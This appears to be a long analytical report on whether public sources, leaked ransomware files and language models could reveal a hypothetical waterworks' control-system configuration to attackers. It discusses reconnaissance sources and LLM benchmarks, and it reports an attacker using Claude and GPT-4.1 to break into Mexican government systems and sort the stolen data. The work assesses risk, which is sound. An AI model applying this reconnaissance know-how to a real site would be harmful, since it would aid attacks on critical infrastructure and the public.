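Employers advertising for a control engineer usually name the products applicants must know. An advertisement from Quillmere's owner might therefore reveal the make of the controllers, the software that runs the operator screens and perhaps the data historian. Applicants don't need to know network addresses or alarm limits, so the advertisement would not contain them.

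If a company runs a dozen waterworks, the products listed in its job advertisement may cover all of them without showing which products each one uses. The list may include a system that the company is about to remove or has not yet installed. Personnel departments also reuse old advertisements, so a recently dated one may contain outdated information.

Staff and contractors reveal similar facts in their online profiles. FireEye noted that people describe their part in major control system projects on professional networks. INCIBE's *Open Intelligence in Industry*, from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, points out that LinkedIn profiles can identify experts in particular technologies as well as business relationships. A contractor who writes "new controllers for Quillmere, 2014" has published a dated fact about a specific site. The entry will probably stay online after the site replaces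 those controllers, because people rarely edit their old jobs.

FireEye's best example of finding information about a specific site began with a phone app review, in which an engineer at a company that automates oil and gas facilities explained what the app was for. From that old post, the analysts identified the engineer, several coworkers, the equipment at the facility and other sites that used the same arrangement. This is a small example of the mosaic effect, since the engineer probably hadn't thought of the review as information about several plants.

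But the analysts had not chosen the facility in advance. They came across a revealing review and traced it to the sites, whereas an attacker interested in Quillmere would need somebody to have written such a review about Quillmere. FireEye's other finds have the same limitation. The company did not pick a plant and try to work out its configuration, and it reported what its analysts had found but not how often they had found nothing. The talk therefore shows that revealing facts about some sites are public, but not how much an outsider could learn about a given site.

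Dragos' *OSINT Primer at RSAC Security Conference*, about a 2020 talk, describes open-source intelligence as valuable in the early stages of an attack, when attackers choose targets and look for ways in. Product names and engineers' names are enough for much of that work.

### Photographs

If the label is legible, a photograph is better evidence of a controller's make and model than a tender, because it shows installed equipment rather than what somebody wanted to buy. Photographs can also reveal part of a system's arrangement, as the Natanz pictures did.

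Intruders have collected published photographs that show details of control equipment. CISA's *Advanced Persistent Threat Activity Targeting Energy and Other Critical Infrastructure Sectors* (2018), a US government alert, describes a campaign against energy, nuclear, water, aviation and manufacturing organisations that had begun by May 2017. The intruders downloaded a small picture from a company's public human resources page. At full size, it was a high-resolution photograph whose background showed the models and status of control equipment.

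In Quillmere's terms, the picture could have contained facts 1 and 3 and a trace of fact 12, but only as they were when the photographer took it.

Nobody has reported what the intruders did with it. CISA discusses their open-source research mainly as preparation for deceptive emails to staff, which a product name could make more convincing. In a second alert that month, DHS and FBI attributed the campaign to the Russian government and reported that the intruders had gained remote access to energy companies' networks and collected information about control systems there. According to FireEye, the intruders searched the companies' file servers for wiring diagrams and control panel layouts.

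The same group used public material and still broke in to look for the arrangement of the equipment. This does not prove that the public material was insufficient, because the intruders may have wanted access to the networks anyway. But they evidently thought wiring diagrams were worth a break-in, and Green and colleagues thought outsiders could hardly get documents of that kind.

### What staff publish by mistake

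Site-level facts other than product names also reach the public. In May 2021 the investigative journalism group Bellingcat reported that American soldiers in Europe had put security details of nuclear weapons bases on public study-card websites. The soldiers had made the cards to memorise what their duties required, apparently without realising that anyone could read them. Some cards had been online since 2013. The cards disappeared after Bellingcat asked NATO and the US military about them.

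People make study cards for facts they cannot work out by reasoning, such as arbitrary local details and procedures, and these are also the hardest facts for an outsider to infer. The case is therefore evidence that more than harmless, general information gets out, even at sites with the strictest security. It is unusual, though, because few workplaces make their staff memorise so much. A reader of an eight-year-old card also could not know whether the base had since changed its procedures.

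FireEye found even more detailed material on websites where people upload suspicious files to check them for malicious software. Employees had uploaded company documents without understanding that other users could download them. FireEye's conference slides list several types, including engineering diagrams, configuration documents and purchasing papers. The internal records that Green and colleagues had compared included the first two types.

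Nobody had to break in to get these files, but the companies had not meant to publish them, which makes the files similar to leaked ones. FireEye did not report how many companies the documents came from or whether the set for any plant was complete. An attacker cannot count on an employee at the target company making this mistake.

### Checking a public map of the power grid

Most of this evidence is individual finds, which show that a fact can become public but not how complete or accurate the public information is. Klauzer, Maier and colleagues (2024) tested a public source more systematically in *Fostering security research in the energy sector*. They built a model of Austria's power grid from OpenStreetMap, a world map that volunteers draw and correct, and compared it with reference data.

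OpenStreetMap has more than 10 million registered users, who map power lines and substations as they do roads and buildings, according to *Building Power Grid Models from Open Data* (2026). In 2004, RAND studied for the US government whether such information helps attackers. *Power Grid Modelling* (Klauzer and Ullrich, 2020) is an early account of the Austrian project. Security researchers had no access to detailed models of the grid, so Klauzer and Ullrich wanted to know whether OpenStreetMap's map of it was reliable and whether it would be useful to an adversary.

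The map showed lines and substations but not which were connected. The researchers had to infer the connections, so their model already contained information that the map did not. They began by looking for lines that passed within a kilometre of each substation.

The 2024 study added the comparison, which Neuendorf (2024) describes in *Making the Leap from an OSM-based Model of the Austrian Power Grid*, a master's thesis that builds on the model. Klauzer and colleagues assembled reference data from Google Street View, general information from the grid operators, other research projects and further public sources, then checked how much of the model agreed with it.

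| Part of the Austrian grid | Agreement with the reference data |
|---|---|
| Lines at 380 kilovolts | 100% |
| Lines at 110 and 220 kilovolts | 97% |
| Substations at extra-high voltage | 97% |
| Substations at high voltage | 87% |
| Power plants | 81% of plants, with 87% of national generation |

The test for electricity consumption was looser. In 97 percent of cases, the centre of a municipality was within 15 kilometres of the nearest substation in the model. This makes the connection plausible but does not establish which substation supplies the municipality.

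The largest lines were complete, but the model failed to match about one in eight high-voltage substations and one in five power plants. The unmatched plants were mostly small, since the rest accounted for 87 percent of generation. Neuendorf's summary does not separate objects the map lacked from objects it showed incorrectly.

The reference data also came from public sources, so the comparison could not reveal a substation missing from all of them. The evidence is better for the largest lines. The *OSM-AT Data Processing Pipeline* documentation for PyPSA-AT, a model of Austria's energy system, cites a separate 2024 study that compared OpenStreetMap with the grid operator's official records and found strong agreement at 220 and 380 kilovolts.

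Neuendorf tried to use such a map to calculate how electricity flowed through the grid in every quarter of an hour of January and July 2019. His model initially consisted of 16 unconnected pieces, at least partly because it contained no underground cables. The largest piece held 558 of the 597 connection points, and Neuendorf ignored most of the other pieces. But some large power plants were in the smaller pieces, and he had to attach them by hand to a nearby substation.

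He also had to guess several quantities. He had no data on reactive power, the part of an alternating current's power that moves back and forth without doing useful work, so he set it at a tenth of the ordinary power. He also had no record of how much each plant was generating at a given time, so he kept generation constant. With these assumptions, the calculation found a solution for 75 percent of the intervals in January and 85 percent of those in July.

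Some of the solutions were plainly wrong. In nearly all of them, five substations near the border with Germany and Switzerland had voltages of about 680 kilovolts, although their equipment was meant for 380. Neuendorf suspected this was because the model lacked the connection to the rest of Europe's grid. The model reproduced some general patterns, such as higher losses when people used more electricity. But a map with every 380-kilovolt line in the right place still gave impossible voltages, because how a grid runs depends on more than its lines.

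Other countries' maps have similar gaps. *Building Power Grid Models from Open Data* lists four: OpenStreetMap omits the electrical properties of lines, often shows parallel circuits as one line, has no data on demand, and lacks the voltage of some lines (about 15 to 30 percent in the United States). Underground equipment is missing partly because the mappers permit it only in exceptional cases, according to slides from FOSDEM, a conference on open-source software.

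Less is public about the local grids that supply streets and houses. Gebhard, Tundis and Steinke write in *Automated Generation of Urban Medium voltage Grids* that data on these grids are usually not available. Their method generates realistic city grids from street layouts, land use and other open data. The generated grids are useful for research because they resemble real ones, but they cannot be relied on to show which cable supplies a particular hospital.

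The results for Austria's largest lines are probably close to the best that open sources can offer for any infrastructure. Pylons stand in open fields, and thousands of volunteers can check them against satellite pictures. For Quillmere, the same map would show the reservoir and the pump house but none of the twelve facts, because the controllers are in a cabinet inside.

### Which of Quillmere's twelve facts would be public

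The ratings in the table are estimates of where each fact might appear, based on judgement because none of these studies counted how often each kind of fact becomes public. The ratings exclude files leaked or uploaded by mistake.

| No. | Unknown fact | Procurement records | Manuals and patents | Job advertisements and staff profiles | Photographs | Normal public trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
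| 1 | Make and model of the controllers | Often | No | Often | Sometimes | Yes |
| 2 | Software version on the controllers | Rarely | No | Rarely | Rarely | Little |
| 3 | Product behind the operator screens | Often | No | Often | Sometimes | Yes |
| 4 | Product that serves as data historian | Sometimes | No | Sometimes | No | Sometimes |
| 5 | Which controller runs which pumps and valves | Sometimes, in part | No | No | Rarely | Partial |
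| 6 | Which sensors send readings to which controller | Rarely | No | No | Rarely | Little |
| 7 | How the control network is separate from the office network | Sometimes, in part | No | Rarely | No | Partial |
| 8 | Where the purely mechanical safeguards are | Sometimes, in part | No | No | Sometimes | Partial |
| 9 | Network addresses of the controllers | No | Factory default only | No | No | None |
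| 10 | Address inside the controller for each reading and command | No | Format only | No | No | None |
| 11 | Set points and alarm limits | No | Permitted range only | No | Rarely | None |
| 12 | What is running, open, shut or out for repair today | No | No | No | A past moment only | None |

Facts 9 to 12 normally don't appear in public documents, because nobody outside the waterworks needs them. A bidder can price new controllers without their network addresses, and an applicant can learn the alarm limits after starting the job. Facts 5 to 8 may be partly revealed. If Quillmere's owner advertised for a one-way gateway, for example, an outsider would learn that it planned to separate two networks, but not whether an older connection between them was still in use.

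Public documents are therefore often enough for recognition. They normally lack the network addresses needed for a crude effect and show only part of how the networks are separated, so an intruder would have to discover the rest during the intrusion. For a controlled effect at a site like Quillmere, the first premise is normally false unless someone has leaked internal files or published them by mistake.

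An outsider could still try to estimate some of the missing facts from public ones. The height of the reservoir's overflow, for instance, limits how high a useful high-water alarm can be set, but the engineers could have chosen any of several lower levels.

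## Leaked and stolen documents

Leaked and stolen documents can contain details that public ones leave out, such as network addresses and alarm limits. Many reach the internet through ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand money to unlock them. The criminals often copy the files first, threaten to publish them, and post them on a leak site if the company refuses to pay. Visitors usually need Tor, a free browser for anonymous connections, but no account or password.

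### One leak in seven

In January 2022 the US security company Mandiant published a study of how often these leaks contain OT documents. Its analysts started with the 2021 leaks they knew of and narrowed them down in steps, according to Industrial Cyber's *Mandiant reveals that multifaceted extortion leaks represent a risk*.

| Step | Number of leaks |
|---|---|
| Leaks that ransomware groups released in 2021 | Over 3,000 |
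| Leaks from industries likely to use OT | About 1,300 |
| Leaks the analysts picked from file lists and other clues, and retrieved | A couple of hundred |
| Leaks they analysed by hand | About 70 |
| Leaks in which they found sensitive OT documents | At least 10 |

Mandiant found OT documents in ten of the 70 leaks it examined, which gave its headline figure of one in seven. The true share for industrial leaks could be higher or lower. The analysts chose leaks partly because the file lists looked promising, which would raise the measured share. They also searched each leak only superficially, so they may have missed OT documents in the other 60. Even in a random sample of 70, ten finds would be compatible with a true share of about 8 to 24 percent.

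The documents included network and engineering diagrams, pictures of operator screens and information about outside service providers. Mandiant also analysed a leak from a large Latin American oil and gas company that contained usernames and passwords, network addresses, equipment labels and manufacturers' names. Mandiant's Nathan Brubaker said in The CyberWire's *Implications of data leaks of sensitive OT information* (2022) that one of the worst leaks had passwords for almost everything, wiring diagrams and descriptions of the process.

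A similar leak from Quillmere's owner could supply most of the twelve facts. Network diagrams might show how the control network is separated from the office network and which addresses the controllers have (facts 7 and 9). Wiring diagrams could show which equipment each controller runs (fact 5). Finding the addresses inside the controllers (fact 10) would require a more specific document, such as an engineer's copy of the controller program. No leak could supply the plant's state today (fact 12).

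How often a leak contains that much about one site is unknown. Mandiant's analysts moved on to the next leak as soon as they found some OT documents, so they counted any leak with something useful in it, even if that was far less than a whole configuration.

An attacker also can't choose whose files leak. Someone targeting Quillmere would have to wait for criminals to steal and release files from its owner or a supplier. The wait could be long, since 56 percent of the nearly 1,400 industrial victims in Mandiant's *Uncover Operational Technology Threats with Data Collection* were in manufacturing or in construction and engineering. An attacker willing to target any waterworks can pick one whose files are already online.

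Nobody seems to have repeated Mandiant's count, and the newer figures cover attacks rather than leaked documents. Dragos identified 1,211 ransomware incidents at industrial organisations in the last quarter of 2025 and another 1,020 in the first quarter of 2026. A single quarter now brings almost as many incidents as the 1,300 industrial leaks Mandiant found for all of 2021. Data theft has also become more common. Mandiant suspected it in 77 percent of the ransomware intrusions it analysed in 2025, up from 57 percent the year before.

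There are therefore probably more leaked OT documents than before, but one seventh of 1,020 would not be a reliable estimate of their number. Dragos counts attacks that no group has claimed, such as one on a water treatment plant in Minot, North Dakota. It also warns that ransomware groups exaggerate. In February 2026 the ransomware group Qilin claimed to have taken nearly a terabyte of data from Conpet, Romania's oil pipeline operator. As proof it published pictures of what it said were internal documents, financial records and passport scans.

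### One supplier, many clients

A single theft can expose many sites if the victim works for all of them. Engineering firms design plants, system integrators connect and program the control equipment, and manufacturers support what they have sold. All three keep files about their clients. Such companies accounted for 139 of the 1,020 incidents that Dragos counted, and one of the leaks in Mandiant's study came from an integrator.

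In October 2022 attackers stole data belonging to several electric utilities from Sargent & Lundy, a Chicago engineering firm that has designed more than 900 power stations. CNN obtained a memo describing the theft, and the blogger Dissent (2022) relayed the news in *Hackers stole data from multiple electric utilities in recent ransomware attack*.

Such thefts change the arithmetic of attacking many targets. Suppose that breaking into a contractor costs *B*, that its files cover *k* sites, and that finding and reading the files on one site costs *R*. The site-level study, *S* in the earlier formula, then costs

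*S* = *B*/*k* + *R*.

For someone who downloads the files after another person has stolen and published them, *B* is zero and only the reading is left.

But files about many clients may still contain little about how their control systems are set up. Early in 2026 a seller offered 139 gigabytes of data from Pickett and Associates, a Florida engineering firm, for 6.5 bitcoin, a little under $600,000. The 892 files supposedly concerned three large American utilities, according to ITPro's *Hacker offering US engineering firm data online after alleged breach*. TechRadar's *Hackers claim breach of engineering firm* reports that Pickett declined to comment, so the seller's description of the contents remains unconfirmed.

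Dragos wrote that this data would give an adversary in-depth insight into the utilities' current operations and design. The seller's list suggests that the insight would be narrower. More than 800 of the files were raw laser surveys, which record the shape and position of power lines, substations, trees and the ground. They would be far more precise than OpenStreetMap, but they do not record a controller's address or an alarm limit. The design files in the same set might reveal more.

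Contractors' files mostly describe a plant as the contractor designed or delivered it. The IAEA noted that suppliers of turn-key nuclear plants did not always hand over all the design documents, so a contractor's files can be more complete than the owner's. But a contractor who finished work at Quillmere in 2014 would have no record of what the owner's engineers changed in 2019.

### How leaked files age

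Brubaker, like the NCSC, thought that information about OT stays useful to attackers for a long time, and he said the equipment lasts 20 to 30 years. He imagined an attacker finding a leak after five or ten years, with 80 percent of it still relevant. The 80 percent was an illustrative figure that he had not measured.

Even if the 80 percent estimate is about right, the outdated 20 percent may include the facts an attacker most needs. An owner who learns of a leak can change the passwords and, with more effort, the network addresses, but is unlikely to move the pipes. Someone reading the files years later cannot tell from them whether the owner made any of these changes.

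Many owners probably do too little when their data is stolen. Brubaker said that many organisations may not have known that their data had been stolen, and that those that do know have a lot of work to go through it. If thieves stole the data from a contractor, the owner depends on the contractor to find out which clients' files they took.

The date of a leak is also only the latest possible date for its documents. Someone who copies a whole file server gets the current drawings along with old versions and proposals that nobody built. Copies then keep circulating, as when somebody reposted the Latin American oil company's files in an underground forum.

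### Sorting the files with AI

The size of leaks used to give victims some protection. Brubaker guessed that the 70 leaks his team analysed came to 20 or 30 terabytes, or about 350 gigabytes each. A leak of that size would contain nearly 60 billion words if it were all plain text. Mandiant had its own software for a first pass, but people who knew control systems did much of the work by hand, going through lists of files and looking at pictures.

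A recent attack on the Mexican government shows how much of this reading a language model can do. The security company Gambit Security recovered a large collection of the attacker's material and published its technical report in April 2026. It found that the attacker had broken into at least nine government bodies between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026. According to Gambit's first findings in Claims Journal (2026), the attacker took 150 gigabytes of data and does not appear to have ties to a foreign government. SC Media noted that Mexico's tax authority and electoral institute dismissed the reports of a breach.

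The attacker used Anthropic's Claude for much of the break-in and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to analyse the data collected. SOCRadar's *Claude Code & ChatGPT Used to Steal Millions of Records* (2026) gives the figures from Gambit's report. A program gathered information, including running programs, settings and login details, from 305 of the tax authority's servers and passed it to GPT-4.1, which produced 2,597 structured reports. Dragos' *AI in the Breach*, written after the company helped Gambit with the investigation, also describes GPT models turning the collected data into structured Spanish text.

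Without a model, one person could hardly have written 2,597 reports in seven weeks while also running the break-ins. Reading therefore no longer has to be the slow part, and someone with a large leak could give a model much of the sorting that Mandiant's specialists did by hand. This lowers *R* in the formula for contractors, but not to zero, because a model cannot speed up downloads, which took Mandiant hours or days per leak and often failed. Having a model read 60 billion words would also be expensive, so somebody still has to narrow down the files first.

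Engineering files are harder to work with than the data in the Mexican case. Servers list their programs and settings as text, in much the same format everywhere, but a leak from an engineering firm may consist of scanned drawings, photographs of screens and project files that open only in the manufacturer's software. A report on one server can be useful by itself, whereas working out how Quillmere controls a pump might take a drawing, a parts list and a controller program together.

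The Mexican attacker had another advantage over someone with only a leak, because the attacker could still reach the running machines the data came from. Acting on a report could therefore quickly reveal a mistake in it. Gambit's count doesn't show how many reports were correct. Most of what the attacker took was about people, such as 195 million taxpayer records, and the closest thing to engineering data was a few thousand procurement and bid records from Monterrey's water utility. The case is good evidence that AI can sort stolen data with little effort, but it doesn't show whether a model could work out a plant's configuration from leaked drawings.

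### Whether a leak is an open source

A leaked network diagram meets the test for open-source inference because its readers never access the target system, but someone broke into a network or betrayed an employer's trust to get it.

The argument for calling leaked documents open is that downloading them leaves no trace on the victim's network, so the owner can neither notice the download nor stop it. According to Industrial Cyber, Mandiant made the same point when it wrote that leaks can inform sophisticated attackers while limiting their costs and their exposure to defenders. These are the advantages described in the replacement claim, and an attacker gets them whether the diagram came from a tender or a leak site.

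The argument against counting leaked files as open sources concerns where they come from. If thefts stopped, public bodies would still publish tenders, but there would be hardly any new leaks and the old ones would slowly go out of date. The difference is harder to ignore when someone pays for the files. Brubaker said that some criminals sell a victim's files to a single buyer before anyone else can see them. That buyer is paying for a break-in that has already happened. ODNI's definition of open-source intelligence includes commercially available information, but if that covered stolen files on a criminal forum, it would be hard to exclude files from a theft the buyer had ordered in advance.

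Which argument matters more depends on whether the replacement claim is about one attacker or attackers in general. If leaks don't count as open, the attacker has only public documents, and the first premise normally fails for a controlled effect. If leaks do count, an attacker might learn most of Quillmere's configuration without breaking in, and the premise could come close to holding for a site with a bad enough leak. The only information certain to be missing would be the current state of the plant.

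The label makes no difference for attackers in general, because somebody still had to break in. Many people can use the documents from one theft, so attackers as a group may need fewer break-ins, but they will need new ones as long as plants keep changing.

Counting leaked documents as open also makes AI look more capable than it is. If a stolen network diagram shows the controllers' addresses, an engineer can read them off without inferring anything. A model may usefully find the diagram among a million other files, but the addresses were available because someone stole the diagram.

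It is unclear how much the most capable attackers rely on data stolen by others. WaterISAC, which shares security information among water utilities, warns in *Critical OT Data Leaked on Ransomware Extortion Sites* that lost data often reaches advanced adversaries, who use it for reconnaissance. But when Mandiant gave examples of reconnaissance data that had helped in physical attacks, namely the Ukrainian power cuts of 2015 and 2016 and Triton, it attributed the data to state-backed espionage. Such groups may prefer to steal data themselves because they can choose the plant, while a leak covers only the company that the criminals robbed.

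## How well language models join scattered facts

The second premise of the replacement claim is that AI can find and join the facts an attacker needs. Public facts about Quillmere would be spread over tenders, job advertisements, staff profiles and suppliers' brochures, which different people wrote years apart for different readers. Each fact looks harmless by itself, so the mosaic effect would arise only when somebody combined them.

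The classic demonstrations of joining scattered facts concern people. Latanya Sweeney showed that postcode, date of birth and sex together single out 87 percent of Americans. Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov used a few film preferences to link anonymous Netflix ratings to public profiles on the film website IMDb. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites both results and explains that anonymous accounts still stayed fairly safe because an attacker needed either data in neat tables or a skilled investigator, and investigators saved their time for valuable targets. Language models can work from ordinary text for a few dollars per target.

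### Four ways to arrive at a fact

People who say that AI has "pieced together" a configuration may mean any of four operations.

| Operation | Example at Quillmere | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a stated fact | A job advertisement names the make of the controllers | The advertisement is old, or covers another of the company's waterworks |
| Joining stated facts | An award notice names the contractor for Quillmere's new controllers, and the contractor's brochure names the model it installed that year | The notice and the brochure are about different projects |
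| Inferring an unstated fact | A tender asks for a spare part that fits only one series of controller, so Quillmere must have that series | The part also fits a series that the reader didn't know about |
| Guessing from what is usual | Most waterworks of this size set the high-water alarm at a certain level, so Quillmere probably does too | Quillmere is an exception |

Finding, joining, inferring and guessing can all produce the same confident sentence about Quillmere's controllers, but the evidence behind it differs. Someone who finds or joins facts can point to the documents that contain them. An inference also needs a rule, often from a manual, such as which parts fit which controllers. A guess requires knowing only that Quillmere is a waterworks, so it presents general knowledge about waterworks as a fact about this one.

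The mosaic effect covers joining and inferring, but not finding or guessing. If a single document reveals a fact, that document was never harmless, and a guess doesn't combine any facts about the site.

Models often mix inference with guessing. In the high-water alarm example, a model can soundly rule out levels above the reservoir's overflow, but picking one particular level below it is a guess. A model that gives a single number has done both, and the reader can't tell how much of that number came from the evidence.

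A language model's guesses are often right because engineers tend to follow conventions. For an attacker who doesn't care which waterworks they disrupt, a guess that is right at seven sites out of ten may be good enough. Guesses are least reliable where a site departs from convention, and those departures are much of what an attacker has to learn about a custom-built system.

### Searching the web for obscure facts

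Language models have become very good at finding and joining facts on the web. The usual test is BrowseComp, a 2025 set of questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *LoHoSearch* that the best scores rose from 30 percent to over 90 percent in barely ten months.

The leading models now score so close together that the test hardly separates them. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists 91.5 percent for Astra and 90.8 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) gives 91.2 percent for the Chinese model Kimi K3. R&D World (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 reached 88.0 percent as a single agent and 93.3 percent as a team of agents.

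Zhao and colleagues think these scores make the task look easier than it is. The people who wrote the questions tended to choose subjects they knew, which are usually popular and closely linked to one another. For LoHoSearch, the researchers instead had a program use the links between 7.62 million Wikipedia pages to pick little-known subjects that resemble many others. Several subjects fit each clue in a question, but only one fits them all. A language model turned the clues into questions, and human reviewers checked the 544 that remained after filtering.

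GPT-5.5 answered 34.74 percent of these questions correctly, and no other model reached 16 percent. GPT-5.5 had scored 84.4 percent on BrowseComp, and the size of the drop shows how much a score depends on how well known the subject is. The models tested were from the first half of 2026, so today's would probably do better.

When a smaller model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, tried each question 16 times, at least one answer was right for 38.3 percent of the questions, against 9.3 percent for a single try. The higher figure overstates the practical gain, because someone without the answer key has to choose among the 16 answers. Taking the one in which the model expressed the most confidence gave 24.6 percent.

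An attacker interested in Quillmere would have the advantage of knowing the target's name. The models in these tests had to work out from clues which subject the question was about. In other respects, Quillmere resembles the LoHoSearch subjects more than the BrowseComp ones. Few pages mention a small waterworks, and its contractor may have installed similar equipment at dozens of others.

Every question in both tests has an answer. The LoHoSearch researchers confirmed that each answer was in Wikipedia before asking for it. A score above 90 percent on BrowseComp is good evidence that a model would find Quillmere's job advertisement and connect it with the right brochure, if both are online. It is no evidence that the model would find the alarm limits, which are probably not online, or notice that they are missing.

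### Inferring what people did not write

Most research on inferring unstated facts has focused on people. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) gave language models comments from 520 Reddit users and asked them to infer eight attributes of the writers, including location, age and income. In one example, the writer mentioned always getting stuck at a junction "waiting for a hook turn". GPT-4 concluded that the writer came from Melbourne, because drivers there are known for that manoeuvre.

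GPT-4 was the best of the nine models. Its first answer was right for 85.5 percent of the attributes, and one of its first three was right for 95.2 percent. It was most accurate on sex, at 97.8 percent, where random guessing would be right half the time, and least accurate on income, at 62.5 percent. The researchers estimated that the models cost a hundredth as much as human readers and took 1/240 of the time.

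They then ran the comments through a commercial tool that removes names, places, dates and similar details. GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from about 86 to about 55 percent. Accuracy fell most, from 85.0 to 43.9 percent, on the attributes that human readers had rated easiest, typically because the writer had more or less stated them. On those rated hardest, it fell only from 69.2 to 61.5 percent, although very few attributes were in that group. The tool was therefore fairly good at hiding facts that the writer had stated, but much worse at keeping a model from inferring the rest.

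The researchers did not know where the Reddit users really lived. They read the comments, wrote down what they could infer, and kept only the answers of which they were at least quite certain. GPT-4's score is therefore the rate at which it agreed with careful readers on questions that the text could answer. The test left out facts that nobody could have inferred from the comments. This limitation matters a great deal for configurations, because an equivalent test on Quillmere would leave out the network addresses and alarm limits.

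Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested whether a model could combine hints it had never seen together. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on separate statements, each giving the distance between a real city and one labelled only "City 50337". The named cities were all at least 2,000 kilometres away, and the researchers added small errors to the distances. No single statement revealed the location of City 50337. After training, the model could identify it as Paris and use this to answer questions about its country and food.

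The result shows that a model may still learn a fact deleted from its training material if hints of it remain. But the model had about 5,000 statements for each hidden city, all measuring the same thing, and the answer was a famous place it already knew. Quillmere's documents would contain perhaps two or three hints about any one fact, and no model has encountered Quillmere's alarm limit before. Treutlein and colleagues called the ability unreliable, particularly for smaller models and more complex structures. The same model, GPT-3.5, essentially failed when the researchers put up to 200 of the statements in its prompt and did not let it reason step by step. Current models do reason step by step, so they would probably avoid that failure.

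### Identifying anonymous users at scale

Lermen and colleagues combined the operations in February 2026. Their test covered 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. They removed the links, names and other direct identifiers, then gave a summary of each user's posts to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent correctly identified 226 of the 338 users, or 67 percent. It gave a wrong name 25 times and otherwise gave no answer, so about 90 percent of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost between one and four dollars.

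In a larger test of the method, the researchers started with 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for the matching accounts among about 89,000 on Hacker News. When tuned so that 99 percent of its matches were right, the system found 45.1 percent of the accounts, while a version of the older Netflix method found 0.1 percent. Most of the improvement came from having a model reason about the most likely candidates. A search for similar profiles without that step found only 4.4 percent.

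The system found a somewhat smaller share of the accounts when there were many more candidates. When the researchers accepted one wrong match in ten, it found 68.3 percent of the accounts among 1,000 candidates and 55.2 percent among 89,000. It found a larger share when people had written more. In a separate test, the researchers split the posts of Reddit users who discuss films into two sets and tried to match the sets again. The system found 3.1 percent of the users when only one film appeared in both sets and 48.1 percent when ten or more did.

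Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that the people in the first experiment were easier to identify than most, because someone who links a forum account to a LinkedIn profile isn't trying to hide. They also tried the agent on real anonymous transcripts of interviews with scientists about their use of AI. It named 11 of 33 scientists. The researchers judged nine of the names to be right, but had no certain way to check.

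They do not think the models noticed anything a skilled investigator would have missed, but the models did lower the price of the work. This supports the second premise in the form that matters for attacks on many targets, because joining facts cheaply would lower *S*, the cost of studying one site, even if a model never did better than a good analyst.

### How far a waterworks resembles a person

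Suppliers often publish success stories without the customer's name, perhaps about "a mid-sized water company in the north" that replaced 14 controllers after a flood. Identifying the company means matching an anonymous description to a known organisation, which is very close to what Lermen and colleagues tested when their agent matched posts to people. FireEye's analysts did something similar by hand when they traced an app review to several oil and gas sites. Models can probably do this well and cheaply, so leaving out the name probably protects customers less than they think.

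For most other facts the resemblance is weaker, partly because there is less to read. An active forum user leaves hundreds of comments, while a waterworks may leave a few dozen documents, mostly about buildings, water quality and money. The film experiment suggests that success can fall steeply when there is little shared detail.

A person's home town is also a different kind of answer from a system's configuration. The town is one item from a list that any model has already learned, and so is a person's name if it is on LinkedIn. Fact 10, the address inside the controller for each reading and command, is a long list that somebody at Quillmere made up. A configuration can also be wrong in more ways. If a model correctly names nine of ten pumps but connects two of them to the wrong controller, its plan would look nearly right and could still fail.

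People reveal information about themselves partly through habits they share with their neighbours, such as local words. Engineers share habits too, which help in inferring the parts of a system that follow from physics or from a standard. But the river and the hill don't determine whether an engineer at Quillmere numbered the controllers from the inlet or from the reservoir.

Finally, the evidence for an identification can be enough to confirm it. If a LinkedIn profile matches a forum user's job, city, university and unusual hobby, the identification is very probably right, and the agent can tell this without asking anyone. The agent can sometimes confirm a product name in the same way, because a tender, a job advertisement and a photograph may all show the same name. But there is usually no public information to check an inferred alarm limit against.

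### What models know about control systems

Models are strongest on type-level knowledge. *CyberCertBench* (Keppler, Elbez and Hagenmeyer, 2026) tested them with multiple-choice questions based on professional certifications, and the best models matched human experts in general networking and IT security. The test also has more specialised questions about OT.

Some type-level knowledge is not in any manual, but models have begun to recover it too. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0 percent of the tasks in a test of working out a program's logic without its source code, up from 55.9 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In 2019, FireEye thought that only well-funded attackers could take control products apart and understand them. That is probably no longer true for software, and the change lowers *T*, the cost of learning about a product once.

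A good score on multiple-choice questions does not guarantee good work on a real case. Palmieri and colleagues contrast two earlier tests. In one, GPT-4o answered 91.25 percent of multiple-choice questions on cybersecurity correctly, against an average of 72.24 percent for human experts. In the other, models had to sort incoming reports, search further and write an assessment, as analysts do. None produced work on complex attackers that analysts would have accepted. Newer models may have closed some of that gap, but joining facts about Quillmere is much more like the second test than the first.

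Two studies from 2025 dealt directly with industrial systems. In one of them, *Leveraging Large Language Models for OT Network Configuration Analysis*, Colletto, Todaro and colleagues (2025) built an assistant that helps owners compare their OT configuration with recommended practice. It used a small model, Llama 3 8B, and reached an accuracy of 60 to 66.67 percent. This result is weak, but so was the model, so it doesn't show what a leading model could do in late 2026. The assistant also had an easier task than an attacker's assistant would, because the owner gave it the configuration and it only had to assess it.

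Taylor, Akbar and colleagues (2025), in *Practically Leveraging LLMs for Manufacturing Cybersecurity*, tested models that read both text and images on a manufacturing plant's problems and a 100-page factory handbook. The models failed to analyse building layouts and network architecture diagrams. This failure would matter to an attacker because an owner records fact 7, how the control network is separated from the office network, in network diagrams.

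### Reading the lines between the boxes

A diagram of a network or a plant consists of items and the connections between them. Early models that could read images identified the items reasonably well but the connections poorly. *FlowExtract* (2026) cites a test on 13,858 flowcharts in which models such as GPT-4V and Claude 3 all had F1 scores below 0.30 for connections. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model misses a real connection or reports one that isn't there.

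Models have improved a great deal since then. In *Knossos and Ariadne*, Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2026) generated 19,200 diagrams by computer, including networks, electrical circuits and workflows, so that they knew every connection in each one. They kept 1,200 of these for testing. They also used 162 real-world diagrams from an existing collection.

| Model | Items, generated diagrams | Connections, generated diagrams | Connections, real network-style diagrams |
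|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 96.8% | 81.1% | 68.7% |
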